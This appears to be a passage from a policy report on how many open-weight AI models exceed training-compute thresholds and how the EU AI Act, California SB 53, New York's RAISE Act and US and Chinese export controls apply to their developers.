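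US export controls, in place since 2022, make the shortage worse for Chinese developers. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Moonshot's disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier. But the controls didn't prevent Chinese companies from training above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro, a closed model, used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The controls better explain why the mid-2025 list has no Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP, although small budgets could have had the same effect.

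Chip shortages may also give developers a reason to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing weights lets a company use the hardware of every other firm that hosts the model. He considers the controls only a partial explanation for Chinese openness. To the extent that he is right, the chip shortage leads developers to release more open models but limits the size of each, which would raise the fixed-line share and lower the moving-frontier share.

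Training compute also depends on how many of a model's parameters are active for each token. Moonshot AI says Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the twelve months before K3's release, but this refers to total parameters. K3 runs only 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks for each token. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, training K3 on the same number of tokens as K2 would have taken 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any open model has used.

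The 3.1-fold annual rise in tokens per active parameter has partly offset this. Epoch AI puts recent open-weight models at 20 times the ratio recommended by the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a 2022 formula for getting the best performance from a given amount of compute. However, most of that increase doesn't come from more compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 17 times as many tokens per active parameter as Llama 3.1 405B because DeepSeek used 2.1 times the tokens with an eighth of the active parameters, so pre-training took about a quarter of the compute.

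Sparse designs alone can't explain the gap between open-weight and closed models, since closed developers can use them too. Sparse designs are also partly a response to small budgets, because they let a developer train a larger model with the same compute.

The strongest explanation for the low share above 10^25 FLOP is that companies choose to keep their largest models closed. Of the 12 developers in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, all but Anthropic, Inflection and Aramco have released the weights of some model above 10^24 FLOP. Those nine trained 25 of the 33 models on the list but have released the weights of only four. If they had released all 25, the share would have been 76% instead of 12%, with no extra chips or money. A single release could change the moving-frontier comparison just as much. If xAI released Grok-3's weights, the largest open model would have used nearly as much training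 compute as Grok 4.

Meta's shifts in release policy had the largest effect on the open-weight share. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta then withheld Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training compute would have been just within a factor of ten of Grok 4's. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By August Meta was returning to open releases. Fortune (2026) reported that it had launched Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. A larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, followed. Lambert described its licence in October, and Amazon (2026) included it among the open-weight rivals to Ergo in December.

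Other companies have moved both toward and away from open weights. Alibaba has kept its Qwen Max flagships closed, and Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that the company was moving further toward closed models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models, open and closed, will pass each threshold. They project that the total compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divide the training compute among models according to their size relative to the largest run, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

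| Year | Total above 10^25 by year-end | Total above 10^26 by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column stays almost flat because the compute available and the size of the largest run grow together, so about the same number of models can be trained near the largest size each year. This result depends on the assumption that companies will keep dividing their compute as they did before 2024. The totals are more likely too low than too high, since the data covers only models that Epoch AI considers notable.

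The number of known models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 24 to 33 in about six months to mid-2025. At that pace, it would have reached 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast median of 45. But only three models above 10^26 FLOP were known by July 2025 (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), at the bottom of the year-end forecast range of 3 to 11. Undisclosed models could easily account for the difference. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a somewhat higher central forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80.

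None of the models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP is open-weight, and open-weight developers are taking longer to reach that threshold than they took to reach 10^25. The first open-weight model above 10^25, Nemotron-4 340B, came 15 months after GPT-4, the first model of any kind at that scale. By December 2026, 22 months had passed since Grok-3 became the first known model above 10^26.

If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, open developers would need 16 or 17 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 to keep a tenth of the total. That is about ten more than now, which seems achievable because several developers are already just below the threshold. Staying near the frontier would be much harder. The same forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by then, so an open model would need more than 10^27 FLOP to be within a factor of ten of the largest. That is at least 26 times the compute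 of Llama 3.1 405B and would cost about $2.6 billion at Denain and Wu's prices, though newer chips should make it cheaper. Few open-weight developers other than very large companies such as Meta, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA could pay for such a run, and they would also have to be willing to release the weights.

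## Which open-weight developers the compute thresholds in law can reach

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers at least one open model each from Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP, and no known open-weight model exceeds it. Even when a model exceeds a threshold, a regulator has to establish how much compute the developer used, get a foreign company to comply, and act before the weights are published.

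### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this upper tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in that total, but the 6ND rule leaves both out.

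Open-source models are exempt from the first two basic duties. They lose that exemption if they pose systemic risk, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, because the licence has to allow free use, modification and redistribution. Mistral Large 2 and Kimi K3 both fail that condition because their licences limit commercial use.

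The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't legally binding, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Every developer counted above 10^24 FLOP has trained a model with more than ten times that compute.

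A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2, a third is 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If an outside company had trained K2 into K2.5, it would have used nearly three times that amount. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most open-weight developers have used to train a whole model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not face all the obligations. But the rule also exempts anyone who removes a model's safety training, because doing so takes very little compute.

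California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model. Deployment includes making the model available for others to copy or modify, so releasing open weights counts. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

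New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Four models tested against the thresholds

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The table below applies the compute thresholds to four well-known cases and is not an official classification.

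| Model | Compute (FLOP) | EU, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Probably below | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 1–3 × 10^25 | Probably above | Below |

Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the EU threshold, but Meta released it before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The delay doesn't cover Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

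GLM-5 would exceed 10^25 FLOP only if Z.ai's later training stages and synthetic data added nearly half as much compute as pre-training did, which would be a lot but is possible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training fell only about 3% short of 10^25 FLOP, so the model very likely exceeds the threshold under the EU's broader definition of training compute.

None of these models is near 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. Some open-weight developers are still subject to the state laws because of their closed models, as xAI is because of Grok-3. But California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so xAI wouldn't have to publish one for a model the size of Grok-2. It would have to publish one if it released Grok-3's weights.

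### Models below the threshold

DeepSeek reported that the base version of V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although DeepSeek had used less than a tenth of the compute. Yet of the two models, only Meta's is subject to the heavier duties under the EU's presumption.

The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk on grounds other than training compute, including its benchmark results, number of parameters and reach in the EU market. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", a standard meant to change over time. The Commission could use that leeway to include a strong model trained with little compute. Meta could also use the changing standard to argue that Llama 3.1 405B, now more than two years old, no longer belongs in the systemic-risk tier, since the Act lets a provider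 contest the compute-based presumption.

The Act's market-reach criteria are harder to apply to open-weight models. They refer to registered users, but people who download a model and run it themselves don't have to register with its developer.

California's law has no equivalent power of designation, but it requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule could reach a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, but only if the regulator could prove where the training data came from.

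### Compute that outsiders can't verify

Whether Kimi K3 exceeds the EU threshold depends on how many tokens Moonshot trained it on, which the company hasn't published. Because K3's weights are open, regulators can download them and count the parameters, but they can't work out the number of training tokens that way. Estimates from benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of two.

The AI Act lets the Commission demand this information, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse or mislead it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could also compare a developer's token count with its records of chip use, since a large discrepancy would be hard to explain.

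Even with better records, an honest developer of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could estimate its compute on either side of 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission's guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A legislature could deal with secrecy more directly by presuming that a model is above the threshold until its developer provides the inputs for the estimate. This would encourage disclosure, but it might also catch small developers with poor records.

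### Developers in other jurisdictions

Of the 26 developers in the earlier table above 10^24 FLOP, only Mistral is based in the EU. But the AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider of a systemic-risk model based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open-source.

The main leverage over a foreign company is access to customers. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order would matter to Moonshot if it wanted to sell subscriptions and API access in Europe, but much less to a developer that only posts weights online and earns nothing from European users.

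A developer can also try to avoid the rules by excluding the EU. According to PPC Land, the original developer remains responsible for a model that others build into products for the EU unless the developer has explicitly ruled out distribution there. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, withheld rights to the multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU. If a European company puts an excluded model into a product, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. The regulator can then act against the company, but the company probably knows little about how the model was trained.

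US state regulators would have similar trouble with Chinese developers. California can sue a company for breaking SB 53, but collecting a penalty is difficult if the company has no staff or assets in the United States.

### Weights that are already online

A withdrawal order can stop a developer from distributing a model, but it can't delete copies others have made. Duties on open-weight developers are therefore most useful when they apply before release. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can happen during training. California requires a transparency report by the time of deployment. Neither law requires regulatory approval before release, so a developer can meet these deadlines and still publish a dangerous model.

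After a model is released, regulators could put duties on the companies that host it. Hugging Face could remove the model's page, and cloud companies could check who was using it or refuse to run it. These duties would work best for very large models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights are about 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, so most people will use it through a host. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so duties on hosts would do little to stop someone who had already downloaded it. Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 makes a website responsible for a model just for storing its weights.

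### Whether compute is the right measure

The case against compute thresholds is that open models trail closed ones by much less in capability than in compute. Open models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index in May 2026. They were six to seven months behind in cyber capability in October.

Those gaps would be far longer if capability depended only on compute. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, or only about 1.7-fold in four months. Yet DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about a fifteenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4 and a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 4, both from 2025. More efficient training explains part of this difference, and learning from the outputs of closed models may explain some of it too. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro's base model but probably took far less compute, which would put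 it further below the EU threshold.

The lag also varies by task. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities is only one part of a cyberattack, so the overall lag in cyber capability could still be longer. But GLM-5.2 was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP and may have used less than 10^25, so a law based only on compute could miss a model with a skill that worries governments.

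Supporters can accept all this and still want a threshold as a first filter. Developers can calculate training compute before a run starts, when there is no model to test. The EU threshold also spares about 20 of the developers above 10^24 FLOP from the heavier duties, including the nonprofit Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative. Extensive safety testing would be a much larger burden for them than for Meta.

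Because open models lag behind closed ones in capability, there is an argument for concentrating on the largest closed models. If these gain a dangerous skill several months before open models do, regulators and defenders have some warning and can prepare. The warning helps only if closed developers disclose what they find and defenders act on it in those months. It also places no duty on the open developer that later releases a model with the same skill.

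One proposed alternative is a relative threshold, which could rise with the largest training run to keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would exclude every known open-weight model, even Llama 3.1 405B, so this approach is a poor choice for a regulator concerned about open weights.

Capability tests measure something closer to the actual danger than training compute does, but they cost more, come later, and give results that depend on how hard the testers try. For open-weight models, testers also have to consider what a model could do after other people fine-tune it or remove its safeguards, since the developer can't prevent either. The most practical design for open models is probably to require tests above a low compute threshold and base any heavier duties on the results. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require tests from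 around 30 open-weight developers, which is manageable, but it would miss small models distilled from much stronger ones.

### Export controls in Washington and Beijing

Governments have also acted against specific models without using a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

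Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

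Anthropic could comply quickly because customers used the models through its service. If Meta received the same order for Llama 3.1 405B, it could take down its own download page, but foreign users would keep their copies. An earlier US rule, announced in January 2025, avoided this problem by exempting open weights. It would have controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Commerce Department dropped it that May.

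China's proposed controls could affect open releases more directly. On 16 October 2026 商务部 (2026), the country's commerce ministry, and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Public comments were due by 15 November. Under the draft, a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, listed:

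- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities among the top ten in the world

The compute test is the same as California's, but the other two tests are much broader. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the second test even though its training compute is well below 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few for the second test, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. The article also describes an open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with more than 2 trillion parameters. If Alibaba has released those weights, it may well be a seventh developer with an open model above 10^25 FLOP.

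A model that meets a test can still have its weights released outside China. The draft excludes technology that is already public, including the published weights of K3 and V4-Pro. For new open-source releases, the ministry promised automatic licences that companies could get almost as soon as they applied, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an API or app. The draft's strictest rule for models would ban exports of models of any size trained on what China classifies as core national data, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*.

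One part of the plan took effect immediately and applies until the final list is in force. It requires companies to register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. So far, the system hasn't blocked either company.

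It does give Beijing a way to intervene before weights go online, which foreign regulators lack. Chinese officials had already discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was showing it could stop open releases but was not yet doing so. If the ministry made licences for open releases harder to get, it could prevent the publication of a successor to Kimi K3, even if training the model took far less than 10^26 FLOP.
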